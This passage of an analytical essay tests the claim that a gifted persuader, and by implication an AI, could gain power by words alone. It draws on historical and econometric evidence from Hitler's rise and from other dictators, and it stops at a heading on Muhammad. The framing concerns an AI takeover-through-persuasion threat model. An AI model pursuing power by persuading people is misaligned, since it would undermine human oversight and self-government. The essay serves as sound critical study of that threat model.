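Hitler had already failed twice to get the powers he wanted from Hindenburg. On 13 August 1932, after Hitler's great success at the polls, Hindenburg offered him the post of vice-chancellor. Hitler demanded full power, and the meeting ended in less than twenty minutes. In November, after further talks, Hindenburg again refused to let him rule by decree. An essay in the New York Review of Books on three histories of these events describes the party as deeply in debt and divided by internal quarrels by then.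 Many observers thought it was finished. On New Year's Day 1933, a writer in the *Berliner Tageblatt* imagined telling his grandchildren about a man everyone used to talk about, called something like "Adalbert Hitler". Turner does not think such hopes were foolish at the time.

Four men rescued Hitler, for reasons that had little to do with his speeches.

Schleicher wanted an authoritarian government with mass support. The upper-class conservatives could not provide that support themselves, so he hoped to use the Nazis for it while keeping them under control. In the spring of 1932 he promised Hitler an end to the ban on the SA and a new election if the Nazis supported his choice of chancellor, Franz von Papen. In December he took the chancellorship himself and tried to split the party by offering the vice-chancellorship to Gregor Strasser, who ran its organisation. Strasser would not fight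 Hitler. He resigned his party posts and went on holiday to Italy, and no bloc of Nazi deputies followed him.

Papen wanted revenge on Schleicher, who had made him chancellor and then pushed him out. On 4 January he secretly met Hitler at the home of a Cologne banker, Kurt von Schröder, and proposed that Nazis and Nationalists should govern together. At first Papen wanted to be chancellor, with Hitler as his deputy. Schröder also raised the limit on what the Nazi party could borrow, which relieved its money troubles.

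Alfred Hugenberg, a newspaper owner who led the Nationalists, wanted to run the economy. His party had done well in November but lost badly in mid-January in the small state of Lippe. The Nazis had campaigned hard there and won back half the votes they had lost. That result strengthened Hitler's position in the talks and is the clearest case of his campaigning affecting them.

Hindenburg disliked Hitler, whom he called "the Bohemian corporal". But he wanted a right-wing government that excluded the Social Democrats, and he needed one that could survive the next meeting of the Reichstag, due on 31 January. Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag without holding new elections. He refused, citing Schleicher's own warning about civil war, and asked Papen to find a government. By then Hindenburg's son Oskar and his chief of staff, Otto Meissner, were also beginning to support Hitler.

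Hitler also compromised, agreeing for the first time to lead a cabinet in which conservatives held most of the important ministries. The new government had only two other Nazis, Wilhelm Frick and Hermann Göring, alongside eight conservatives, including Gürtner, who had saved Hitler from prosecution in 1923. Papen became vice-chancellor and took charge of Prussia, Hugenberg got the economic ministries, and General Werner von Blomberg got defence. Hindenburg could still dismiss Hitler or refuse to sign his decrees, and the Nazis seemed to be past their peak. Papen boasted that he and his friends would push Hitler so far into a corner "that he'll squeak".

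The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor relied on their majority in the cabinet and overlooked control of the police. Frick became national interior minister, and Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry, which controlled the police in most of Germany. The Prussian ministry had answered to the national government since July 1932, because Papen had used the violence in Altona as a pretext to depose Prussia's elected leaders.

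Persuading a few politicians takes a different skill from rousing a beer hall. Turner says that Hitler could hide his fanaticism and seem respectful, even humble, when he wanted something from influential people, and that this ability was what finally made him so dangerous. Kershaw describes him as awkward in small groups in the early 1920s, and says he refused to speak at a friend's wedding because he needed a crowd. Hitler may have learned to persuade small groups later, but in January 1933 he mostly got his way by refusing every lesser offer until the men who needed his party ran out of alternatives.

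### From chancellor to dictator

Hitler immediately got Hindenburg to agree to a new election on 5 March. On 22 February the Prussian authorities enlisted about 50,000 men from the SA, the SS (another Nazi paramilitary) and the Stahlhelm (a nationalist veterans' league) as auxiliary police, so the street fighters could now arrest their enemies.

Five days later someone set fire to the Reichstag building. The police arrested a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene, and the government blamed a Communist uprising. On 28 February Hindenburg signed the Reichstag fire decree, which suspended civil liberties, let the police hold people without trial and allowed the national government to take over the states. Even with thousands of opponents in custody, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote in the 5 March election and needed the Nationalists' 8% for a majority.

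The Enabling Act, which the Reichstag debated on 23 March, let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that broke the constitution. It required a two-thirds majority. The 81 Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and armed SA men crowded the opera house where the Reichstag met. Hitler promised to respect the rights of the Catholic Church, and the Catholic Centre Party voted for the act. It passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against. The 444 votes would have been enough even if all 647 deputies had attended, so the Communists' absence does not explain the result by itself. The Catholic and middle-class parties voted away their own power, partly because they believed Hitler's promises and partly out of fear.

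By July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party. The SA, which had grown to several million men, then became a problem for Hitler because Röhm wanted it to take over the army's role, which alarmed the generals. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 the SS, using weapons and transport from the army, murdered Röhm and much of the SA leadership. They also took revenge on older enemies, killing Schleicher and his wife, Strasser, and Kahr. At least 85 people died. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler combined the offices of president and chancellor, and Blomberg had every soldier swear a personal oath to Hitler.

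During these eighteen months Hitler still gave speeches, which the radio now carried to the whole country, but he could also have his opponents arrested or shot. That makes it very hard to separate the effect of his words from the effect of his police, so an account of how an obscure person gains power by persuasion should rely mainly on the years before January 1933.

### How historians weigh the speaker

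Kershaw thinks that Hitler would have remained a "political nonentity" without his backers in Bavaria. He says that the changed conditions after the war and the motives of Hitler's supporters explain the first breakthrough better than Hitler's personality. Yet he also calls it undeniable that Hitler was indispensable to the rise of Nazism. The Reviews in History review of *Hitler 1889-1936* says that Kershaw is interested both in how Hitler gained power and in how the people around Hitler allowed him to use it, and that Kershaw still considers Hitler the "most talented demagogue of his day".

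Turner emphasises chance, arguing in his book that Hitler could have been stopped at almost any time in January 1933. As Frum reports in the Washington Examiner, Turner accepts that the republic was probably doomed by then, but thinks a military dictatorship under Schleicher was quite possible and would have been far less terrible. He saw "no insuperable obstacles" to it except Schleicher's own lack of will. In an earlier book, *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler*, Turner rejected the Marxist view that large corporations had paid for Hitler's success. He found that the party raised most of its money itself, from dues, collections and tickets to its meetings. This gives some support to the argument for persuasion, since people were paying to hear the speeches. Schröder's help in January 1933 does not refute Turner, because Schröder was only one banker, but it came at a very useful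 moment.

Benjamin Carter Hett's *The Death of Democracy* gives more weight to what German conservatives had wanted for years. The New York Review of Books quotes his judgement that the political right "manufactured" the deadlock of 1932, and that its aim was to deny over half of all Germans a voice in politics. Hett also says that Hitler spoke, as no other politician could, for the millions of Germans who refused to accept the truth about the lost war. Ryback's *Takeover* (2024) uses newspapers and diaries to follow the six months before Hitler became chancellor, and shows his plans failing repeatedly until the final days of January 1933. Ryback concludes that the republic "was murdered and it committed suicide", but he attempts less analysis than Hett.

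Turner and Hett disagree about why Hitler became chancellor, and the difference matters for the argument about AI. If Turner is right, a few men made foolish choices in a particular month, and someone with the same gifts would usually have failed. On Hett's account, the conservatives were going to keep looking for a popular partner, so a leader with enough followers had a reasonable chance of a deal sooner or later. Hett's account makes such a rise more repeatable, but only in a country where powerful people want to end democracy and lack the votes to do it.

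Richard J. Evans, in *The Coming of the Third Reich* (2003), argues that violence was central to what happened next. He rejects the claim that Hitler became dictator legally, and points out that Göring, who presided over the Reichstag, had no right to exclude the Communist deputies when he calculated the quorum for the Enabling Act. Peter Fritzsche, in *Hitler's First Hundred Days*, agrees that coercion mattered but thinks that many Germans sincerely came round to the regime, and that watching the Nazis humiliate their enemies helped win them over. Fritzsche largely agrees with Hett that no surge of public opinion forced Hindenburg to act in January 1933.

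A defender of Alexander's view can reply that the conservatives courted Hitler only because he had a mass party, and that without his gifts there would have been no mass party to court. This is largely right. The men around Hindenburg had offices, estates and the army, but they could not win elections. Strasser, who had built much of the party's organisation, could not take even part of it away from Hitler. And when Hitler was in prison in 1924, the movement split into quarrelling factions, and its vote fell from 6.5% in May to 3% in December. (The economy was recovering at the same time, which probably accounts for some of that.)

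But if the reply is right, persuasion was a necessary cause, and the slump, the sponsors and the SA may have been necessary too. Hitler's career does not support the second premise, that persuasion was the main cause. It fits better with a more modest claim, that he used persuasion to gain followers and then traded their support for an office that other people controlled, which required someone willing to make the trade.

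### Alexander's facts

In his exchange with nostalgebraist, Alexander made several factual claims to show how astonishing Hitler's rise was. Some are more accurate than others.

The figure of fifty-five members when Hitler joined the party is roughly right. His membership number was 555, and the party had started numbering at 501 to look bigger. However, the earliest surviving list is alphabetical, so his number may owe more to the letter H than to the party's size. The party was tiny in any case, and Mayr wrote in 1920 that it had had fewer than a hundred members in the summer of 1919.

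Reviews in History calls Hitler "petit-bourgeois", or lower middle class, which is more accurate than Alexander's description of him as working-class. Hitler's father, Alois, was a customs inspector who had worked his way up from a peasant family. But Hitler became poor as a young man and lived for several years in hostels in Vienna, so Alexander is right that he had neither wealth nor standing.

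Hitler's rise took longer than Alexander's ten years. He needed more than thirteen years to become chancellor and almost fifteen to become head of state. His rise was sudden only at the end, after the slump began.

Alexander also mentions early Nazi leaders remarking, with something like alarm, that everyone who talked to Hitler ended up agreeing with him. The best-known such remark is Drexler's about Hitler's gob, but Drexler sounds more pleased than alarmed, like a party chairman who has found a loud debater.

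The least reliable claim is that Hitler had 90% approval while he was killing millions and fighting on two fronts. Nobody ran honest opinion polls in Nazi Germany. In a plebiscite in August 1934, about 90% of voters approved his taking over the presidency, but there was no free press or legal opposition. Historians sometimes suggest that nine in ten Germans supported him at his peak, around 1938 to 1940, when he had won territory and victories with little hardship for most Germans. The regime's own secret reports on public mood show confidence in him falling after the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, at a time when people could be executed for joking about him.

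## How much of the Nazi vote came from propaganda, and how much from the slump?

Between 1928 and 1932, the Nazi vote soared as the German economy collapsed and the party began to campaign on a scale no rival matched. National vote totals cannot separate these two causes, because both affected the whole country at once. So economists and political scientists have compared places within Germany to see whether the Nazi vote grew faster where Hitler spoke, where people could receive radio broadcasts, where stormtroopers marched or where a bank failed.

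### Hitler's visits

If Hitler's oratory won the votes, his party should have gained most where he spoke. The political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert tested this in a 2018 study in the *American Political Science Review*. They traced 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933 and used election results from 1,000 counties and 3,864 municipalities, according to the Hertie School's press release, *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*. They also accounted for attendance at each event, party membership in each area, and where Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker, had appeared.

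Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the places Hitler visited with the change in similar places over the same period. The figures in this table are invented to show how the method works.

| | Nazi vote before | Nazi vote after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns Hitler visited | 20% | 37% | +17 points |
| Similar towns he did not visit | 16% | 32% | +16 points |
| Estimated effect of a visit | | | +1 point |

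The visited towns finish five points ahead, but they were already four points ahead before Hitler came. Their vote rose by 17 points, while the vote in the other towns rose by 16 without him, so the estimated effect of the visit is only one point. This estimate is correct if the visited towns would also have risen by 16 points without a visit, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They cannot observe what would have happened, so they check whether the two groups of towns moved together in earlier elections. The problem arises because Hitler chose which towns to visit. Modern experiments on AI persuasion avoid it by choosing at random who hears the message.

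Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's appearances had very small effects, limited to particular places and times. They clearly helped him only in the presidential run-off of April 1932, when he gained an estimated one to two points in counties close to where he had spoken. He lost that election by sixteen points. The campaign was unusually short and intense, and Hindenburg made no public appearances, so Hitler's speeches had less competition than usual. The small effects surprised Selb and Munzert, who had chosen Hitler because he seemed the politician most likely to show a strong effect. He had loudspeakers, an aircraft to fly him between cities and a reputation as the best speaker in the country.

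The estimate applies only to Hitler's own appearances, and towns he skipped still had Nazi propaganda. The party held tens of thousands of events before each election, and many of the local speakers had trained by correspondence course. Selb and Munzert therefore measured roughly what Hitler's presence added to the party's ordinary campaign. That effect matters most for Alexander's version of the argument, which attributes Hitler's success to his exceptional skill. The party seems to have done little better at the polls in towns where Germans could hear Hitler in person than it did without him.

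### The radio

Hitler could not have won votes by radio before 1933, because the government never let him use it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two changes in the political content of German radio. From 1926 to 1928 the stations carried music, plays and lectures but no party politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the Young Plan, a new schedule for Germany's reparations payments. The government responded by broadcasting its own politicians and pro-democratic news, and it kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. Then Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations. In the five weeks before the March 1933 election he spoke on the radio 16 times. Nazi politicians made 28 appearances in those weeks, compared with four in the previous ten years.

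Adena and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception. While the government controlled the broadcasts, the Nazis gained less where reception was better. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, close behind the largest party, the Social Democrats, with 24.5%. By the election of March 1933 the Nazis had controlled radio for five weeks, and the effect reversed. Without those weeks of radio the party would have won about 41% instead of 43.9%, so the broadcasts account for roughly a quarter of its gain since November.

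These effects are large, given that two thirds of households still had no radio in 1934, although neighbours often listened together. They are also larger than anything Selb and Munzert found for Hitler's visits. But they support the argument from dictators less than they seem to. Goebbels boasted in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio, but it had cost them votes at every election until Hitler was already chancellor. The government was the most effective persuader on German radio in 1930, yet even with a near monopoly of the medium it could not stop the Nazi vote from doubling by July 1932.

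Adena and colleagues also found that the effect of Nazi radio propaganda depended on a place's history of antisemitism. Elections after 1933 no longer measured public support, so the researchers counted antisemitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, and deportations of Jews before 1942, which they attribute mostly to denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio increased both in places with a long history of antisemitism, which they identified from pogroms during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 or from votes for extreme nationalists in 1924. It reduced both in places with a sizable Jewish community but little such history.

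That reversal is evidence against another possible explanation, that the broadcasts changed nobody's mind and only told antisemites that the state would not punish them. Such a signal might have had no effect in tolerant towns, but it should not have made people there less likely to denounce their neighbours. Adena and colleagues conclude that the radio did change some people's minds, in a direction that depended on what they already thought.

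### The marches in Hamburg

The best evidence that Nazi campaigning won votes before 1933 comes from a street-level study of Hamburg. The party held two marches through the city, on 17 and 20 April 1932, the second by torchlight, with 13,000 participants in all. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the routes from police records and newspapers, and located some 400,000 households from the city's address book. For each of 622 polling stations, they calculated the share of households within 200 metres of a march.

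They estimate that the Nazis gained about one percentage point more at a polling station where every household lived that close than at one where none did (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6 points). The average gain across the city was 5.6 points, so the marches account for less than a fifth of it even on the streets they passed through. The effect was still there in March 1933, more than 300 days later. Before the marches, the Nazi vote had not been growing faster near the routes, which supports the assumption of parallel trends.

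The average combines opposite reactions. The marches increased the number of polling stations with very high Nazi support, but at the low end they drove voters away. Caprettini and colleagues therefore say the marches polarised the city as well as winning it over.

They also found that the effect spread to people who had not seen a march. To work out which neighbourhoods had regular contact, they used deaths from the influenza epidemic of 1918. Flu passes from person to person, so if deaths in two neighbourhoods rose and fell together, their residents had probably been meeting. In 1932, neighbourhoods with no march swung towards the Nazis if they were linked in this way to neighbourhoods where a march had taken place. Such indirect effects make up as much as half of the marches' total effect.

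Caprettini and colleagues found effects similar in size to Selb and Munzert's, although they present their findings as a contrast. A march added about a percentage point to the Nazi vote, and a visit from Hitler before the run-off added one or two. The Hamburg study of marches could detect a small effect more easily, because the average polling station counted only 1,300 votes, while a county might have tens of thousands of people, most of whom never went near a rally. The flu evidence also suggests why the county comparison may underestimate the effect of a visit. If people who heard Hitler talked to friends in the next county, the Nazi vote there would rise too, and the method would subtract that rise from the effect of the visit.

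However, a march is a strange example of persuasion by words. Party leaders did speak at the end of the route, but most people watching from their windows saw columns of disciplined men with flags and torches. Historians explaining the marches' appeal usually mention the impression of order and strength they gave at a time when the republic looked weak. An agitator without thousands of followers could not have made that impression, however well he spoke.

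### Who suffered, and how they voted

King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that the Nazis did best among people whom the slump had made poorer but who were unlikely to become unemployed. This group, which they call the working poor, included shopkeepers, self-employed professionals, domestic servants and people who worked in a family business. In Protestant areas the group swung to the Nazis by many points more than the country as a whole. In Catholic areas some of them, especially servants and farm workers, stayed with the Catholic Centre Party, which the Church supported. Losing a job mostly did not lead people to vote for Hitler. The unemployed, and workers at high risk of losing their jobs, leaned towards the Communists or, in Protestant areas, to a lesser extent towards the Social Democrats. These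 findings carry considerable uncertainty because the ballot was secret, so King and colleagues had to infer how each group voted from district totals.

These differences make sense if voters were choosing the party that seemed most likely to help them. A shopkeeper in debt had little to gain from the Communists, who would have abolished private property. But most social groups moved towards the Nazis by roughly the same amount. King and colleagues explain why a Protestant shopkeeper was more likely to vote Nazi than an unemployed docker, but they do not try to explain why both were more likely to do so in 1932 than in 1928. They regard that general swing as normal, since in most democracies a party that gains nationally gains nearly everywhere, and they think a depression as deep as Germany's would have driven voters away from the established parties in any country.

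Government policy made the slump worse for many of the same people. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree, and Germans called him the "Hunger Chancellor". *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compares 98 cities and 1,024 districts over the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. Where spending fell further, the Nazi vote rose further. A fall of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary around their average) in a city's spending went with a rise of 0.42 standard deviations in its Nazi vote, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.68. Cities that cut health spending more also had higher mortality and larger Nazi gains.

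Among other tests, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, where economic conditions were similar but state budgets differed. The link between austerity and the Nazi vote remained, which suggests it did not arise simply because the cities with the deepest cuts had the worst economies. Once they allowed for austerity, local unemployment usually had no clear relationship with the Nazi vote, which fits King and colleagues' finding about the unemployed.

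Austerity cannot explain much of the Nazis' first large gain, in September 1930, because Brüning had issued his first decree only that July. It fits their losses in November 1932 better, since Papen had begun to relax the policy in the second half of that year and the economy was showing signs of recovery. But other things had also changed since the July 1932 election, including Hitler's public failure to get the chancellorship in August, so the timing is weak evidence at best.

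### One bank failure and another

In July 1931 Danatbank, the second largest bank in Germany, collapsed after a big textile company defaulted on its loans. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,610 companies to identify the towns that depended on the bank. Incomes in those towns fell by 7.8 points more than the average decline of 14 points. Exposure to Danatbank also raised the Nazi vote by up to 2.9 points between September 1930 and July 1932, about 15% of the average gain. Before the collapse, Nazi support had not been growing faster in those towns than in others, even during the first year of the depression.

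Dresdner Bank, which was almost exactly the same size, also failed that summer. Doerr and colleagues found that its failure did similar economic damage but brought no comparable surge in Nazi votes. If hardship alone had produced the votes, the two failures should have had similar political effects.

Doerr and colleagues attribute the difference to how people talked about the banks. Newspapers blamed the crisis on Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and the Nazis presented it as proof that Jews controlled German finance. Dresdner Bank attracted much less of this attention. The effect of Danatbank's failure was also about twice as large, at six points, in towns with a long history of antisemitism. Two banks are a small sample, and they may have differed in some other way that mattered to voters. Still, this is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that the party's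 message won votes the slump alone would not have, by giving people who had lost money somebody to blame, especially where they were already prepared to blame Jews.

Austerity gave the Nazis similar material for propaganda. Brüning issued his last emergency decree in December 1931. Twelve days later, Hitler issued a mass pamphlet attacking it, and predicted that the decree would "help my party to victory". He seems to have understood that his propaganda depended on Brüning's policies.

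### Mercier's claim about propaganda

Many of these results fit the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker deserves their trust. Mass propaganda therefore works mostly on people already inclined to agree with it. On this view, a demagogue succeeds by finding out what many people want to hear and saying it better than anyone else, and he would fail if he tried to lead them where they did not want to go.

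The effect of Nazi propaganda depended on its audience, as Mercier would expect. Nazi radio encouraged persecution in towns with a history of antisemitism and discouraged it in towns without one. The marches in Hamburg won voters in some neighbourhoods and repelled them in others. King and colleagues mention a study of four districts in Hesse by the political scientist Dieter Ohr, which found that Nazi meetings increased the party's vote by an amount that depended on how nationalistic the community was.

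The best reply is that people can be inclined to agree with a party for years without voting for it. In 1928, millions of Germans already resented the Treaty of Versailles, distrusted the republic and disliked Jews, but very few of them voted for the Nazis. Many supported the conservative Nationalists, whose share of the vote more than halved between 1928 and July 1932. A Nationalist who switched to Hitler could keep almost all his beliefs. He only had to decide that Hitler was more likely to act on them, and a good speaker may be able to persuade him of that even if the speaker couldn't turn a socialist into a fascist. Hitler also didn't need to persuade people who disagreed with him, because under proportional representation a little over a third of the vote was enough to make his party the largest in parliament.

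On this reply, Mercier is right about psychology, but propaganda can still matter politically. The reply also weakens the argument from dictators. If a persuader mostly gathers people who already half agree, the number of such people limits how far persuasion can take him, and he cannot raise that limit much by speaking better. Control of a state may change this. Selb and Munzert themselves cite research that found strong and lasting effects of Nazi propaganda after 1933, but by then Hitler was already in power and the party was taking over the media and every other organisation.

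### Effects that reached the whole country

All these comparisons between places leave out any effect that the two groups share. Suppose that, in the invented table, newspaper reports of Hitler's speeches accounted for ten of the points gained in the visited towns and ten of those gained in the others. The estimated effect of a visit would still be one point. A German who never went to a rally could read about Hitler, see his face on a poster and hear colleagues argue about him, and Selb and Munzert's estimate includes none of that influence.

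There is some reason to think that national publicity mattered. Caprettini and colleagues say that the party's 1929 campaign against the Young Plan transformed its electoral fortunes. The referendum against the plan failed because too few people voted, but the campaign made the Nazis partners of the newspaper owner Hugenberg and his Nationalists. The party's breakthrough came in 1930, but the depression had begun by then, so even this case does not separate the effect of publicity from that of the economy.

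The economic studies understate the effect of the slump for the same reason. Every German town suffered from the depression, whether or not it had done business with Danatbank, so the 2.9 points that Doerr and colleagues found measure only the extra harm from one bank. Comparing this number with the 4.1 points for radio or the single point for the marches doesn't show that the slump and propaganda mattered about equally. All three figures are local differences around a national swing of almost 35 points, which none of the studies explains.

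Comparing countries can help show how much the slump mattered. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) found that far-right parties did better where the economy had declined, and that longer-term conditions mattered more than a bad year or two. It covered 171 elections in 28 countries. Hitler was not a factor in most of them, so his talent cannot explain the pattern. But a slump did not always produce a dictator. The United States, whose depression was about as severe as Germany's, elected Franklin Roosevelt.

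### Members, donors and a few powerful men

A speech can also help a party without changing the vote of anyone who hears it. A listener might join the party and put up posters in another town, or give money that pays for somebody else's campaign. Comparing votes in places that Hitler did and did not visit would miss most of these effects. This is a serious omission because a party that relied on local meetings and its own members' money needed many activists.

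*Bowling for Fascism* (2017), the best-known study of Nazi recruitment, attributes much of it to ordinary social life. The economists Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth counted the clubs in German towns, including choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' associations, and compared the counts with records of people joining the Nazi party. In towns where the density of clubs was one standard deviation higher, people joined at least 15% faster. Towns with more party members later gave the party more votes. Whether a club was military or connected with politics didn't seem to matter much, which suggests that members were recruiting their friends.

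In German states with more stable governments, however, Satyanath and his co-authors found no link between the number of clubs and the speed of recruitment. So even persuasion between friends depended on political conditions they had not created.

This is still persuasion, mostly by talking, but it was done by thousands of members among people who already knew and trusted them. Hitler's speeches may have inspired the first recruits in a town, who then brought in the others. If so, his influence was greater than any count of votes near his rallies would suggest, though nobody has measured how much greater. Adena and colleagues found that radio had no effect on party membership before 1933, so recruitment, at least, did not depend on broadcasting.

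Election studies also cannot measure any influence Hitler had in private on a few powerful men. The deal that made him chancellor in January 1933 came after the Nazi vote had fallen. Because it happened only once, no statistical method can estimate how much his manner towards Papen or Hindenburg contributed to it.

### What remains of the second premise

Asking how much of the vote came from each cause assumes that the effects of propaganda and the slump add up, but the Danatbank result suggests that they did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slump alone would have brought the Nazi party 5 points, propaganda alone 5, and the two together 35. Removing either one would then have reduced the party's gain by 30 points, so the same figures would support both a historian who called propaganda the main cause and an economist who chose the slump.

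The second premise is weak if persuasion means only Hitler's own speeches. His presence in a town raised the Nazi vote there by a point or two at most, and he never spoke on the radio before he took office. A defender can appeal to his effect on the national press and on party activists, which may have been large, but nobody has measured it. The premise is stronger if persuasion means everything the party did to win people over, including marches and recruiting among friends. The slump alone doesn't explain why the Nazis gained so much more from it than the Communists did, or why one bank's failure helped them more than another's. But persuasion of that kind required a large organisation as well as a gifted speaker, and it brought the Nazis mass support only after the economy had begun to collapse.

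## Do other rulers fit the pattern, and what do the agitators who failed show?

People who make the argument from dictators also cite Mussolini, Lenin, Stalin, Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Muhammad. Persuasion helped all of them at some point. Muhammad seems to have depended on it most, while the others usually had soldiers, money or an office as well. Other gifted speakers, such as Oswald Mosley in Britain and Charles Coughlin in the United States, attracted large audiences but never came to power.

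### Mussolini

Benito Mussolini, a blacksmith's son, edited the Italian Socialist Party's newspaper, *Avanti*, before the First World War. The party expelled him when he began arguing that Italy should join the war, and he started his own paper, *Il Popolo d'Italia*, with donations from people who also wanted Italy to fight. According to the historian Peter Martland, British intelligence was paying him £100 a week by late 1917 to keep campaigning for the war. Getting Italy into the war may have been Mussolini's greatest success as a persuader. *War, Socialism and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Luca and colleagues, 2020) says that nationalist propaganda led by Mussolini and his paper played a crucial role in Italy's entry, although most of parliament opposed it.

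Mussolini founded the Fascist movement in March 1919, and that November it won no seats in parliament. He got about 5,000 votes in Milan, and *Avanti* joked that someone had fished his decaying corpse out of a canal. His newspaper's sales collapsed, and within weeks almost all the movement's local branches had closed or become inactive. Yet three years later he was prime minister. He was as good a speaker and journalist in 1919 as in 1922, so what happened between those dates must explain most of his rise.

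The Socialists had become the largest party in 1919, with 32.3% of the vote, and were promising to "do as in Russia". In September 1920 workers occupied factories all over the country, and that autumn the Socialists won more than 2,800 of Italy's roughly 8,000 local councils. Landowners in the north, where farm labourers had joined Socialist unions in huge numbers, thought they were about to lose their land.

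Mussolini offered these people an anti-socialist force. In April 1920 a retired general toured towns near Milan, offering industrialists squads of former shock troops to protect them from strikes and riots, and asking for donations, which most of them paid. In Alessandria, Pavia and Arezzo, where there had been no Fascist movement, the landowners' associations set one up. The squads got weapons from these associations or army depots, and drove out from the cities to attack union offices and Socialist councillors. After squads killed ten Socialists in Bologna in November 1920, the government's prefect dissolved the elected council, and squads elsewhere copied the method. One historian's list of political violence up to October 1922 includes 2,123 attacks and 727 killings by Fascists.

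This was closer to selling a service than to converting an audience. Mussolini also didn't fully control the men who provided the service. In August 1921 he signed a truce with the Socialists, but local squad leaders rejected it and he had to give it up.

Giovanni Giolitti, the Liberal prime minister, gave the Fascists respectability by including them in his electoral alliance, the National Blocs, for the election of May 1921. He hoped to use them against the left. The Blocs won 275 of the chamber's 535 seats, of which Fascists and Nationalists together took only 45. No party could form a stable government afterwards, and the violence increased.

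In late October 1922 about 25,000 Fascists gathered to march on Rome. Prime Minister Luigi Facta wanted to send troops to stop them, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused and on 29 October asked Mussolini to form a government. Mussolini travelled to Rome by train. Robert Paxton, in *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004), calls the march a bluff, because the army could probably have dispersed the marchers if the king had ordered it to. Paxton argues that no fascist movement has taken power by a coup against an established state. Mussolini and Hitler both took office because a head of state invited them, on the advice of conservatives who thought they could use them.

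Acemoglu and colleagues tried to measure how much the fear of socialism contributed. Towns with many Socialists differed from other towns in many ways, and a simple comparison could mislead, so they used the number of foot soldiers from each town who had died in the war. These deaths had no relation to a town's earlier politics or economy, but they raised its Socialist vote in 1919, partly because the Socialists had opposed the war. In a sample of 5,775 municipalities, places that the war had pushed towards the Socialists later had more Fascist branches, more Fascist violence and a higher Fascist vote in 1924. The extra votes came from people who had supported the right and centre-right, and the effect was stronger where there were landowners' associations or many wealthy residents.

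Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the red scare may explain as much as 15% of the rise in the Fascist vote between 1919 and 1924. The 1924 election is a flawed measure of popularity, because Mussolini was already in office and his followers were intimidating voters. The results for Fascist branches and violence are better evidence of how he gained power, since most of that activity came earlier. Even if the 15% estimate is right, most of the rise would still have other causes, possibly including Mussolini's speeches and journalism, which the study did not measure.

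### Napoleon, Genghis Khan, Stalin and Lenin

Napoleon Bonaparte came from the minor nobility of Corsica and was a famous general before he held any political office. In November 1799, politicians planning a coup needed a soldier to carry it out and chose him. In his one important speech that week, he tried to win over the lower house of parliament, but the deputies shouted that he should be outlawed, and his soldiers had to pull him out. His brother Lucien, who was presiding, then went outside and told the troops that deputies with daggers were terrorising the house. The troops cleared the hall. Lucien's lie did persuade them, but they were armed and already admired Napoleon.

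Genghis Khan has a better claim to have started with nothing. According to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, the main Mongol source, enemies poisoned his father when he was a boy and his clan abandoned the family. But he came from a leading lineage, and when a rival tribe kidnapped his wife, he used his father's old friendship with Toghrul, the ruler of the Kereit people, to get an army. Over the next two decades or so he won followers from other chiefs, partly by sharing plunder more generously and promoting men for loyalty instead of birth. He defeated the Tatars, then Toghrul, then the Naiman, and an assembly recognised him as supreme ruler in 1206. He must have been good at persuading people to join him, but his victories in battle also gave them a reason to.

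Joseph Stalin, a cobbler's son, is a poor example of a ruler who gained power by persuasion alone. He spoke quietly, with a strong Georgian accent, and his rival Leon Trotsky was a far better orator. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party, a job that let him influence appointments to thousands of party posts. The local secretaries he favoured helped choose the delegates to party congresses, which elected the party's leadership. He also allied with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin. These manoeuvres took skill in dealing with a few colleagues, but Stalin only had to take over an existing dictatorship from inside.

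Vladimir Lenin helped create a dictatorship, and he was a forceful persuader, especially within his own party. In October 1917 he talked a reluctant central committee into planning an armed uprising. But he had spent most of the seventeen years before 1917 abroad, with little influence on events in Russia. Then the First World War brought down the tsar and filled Petrograd with soldiers who did not want to go to the front, and Lenin promised peace. The German government, which wanted Russia out of the war, let him cross Germany by train and sent money to the Bolsheviks, though historians disagree about how much it sent and how much the money mattered. The Bolsheviks got only about a quarter of the vote in the national election held a few weeks after they seized power. When the new assembly met in January 1918, they closed it after one day.

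### Muhammad in Mecca and Medina

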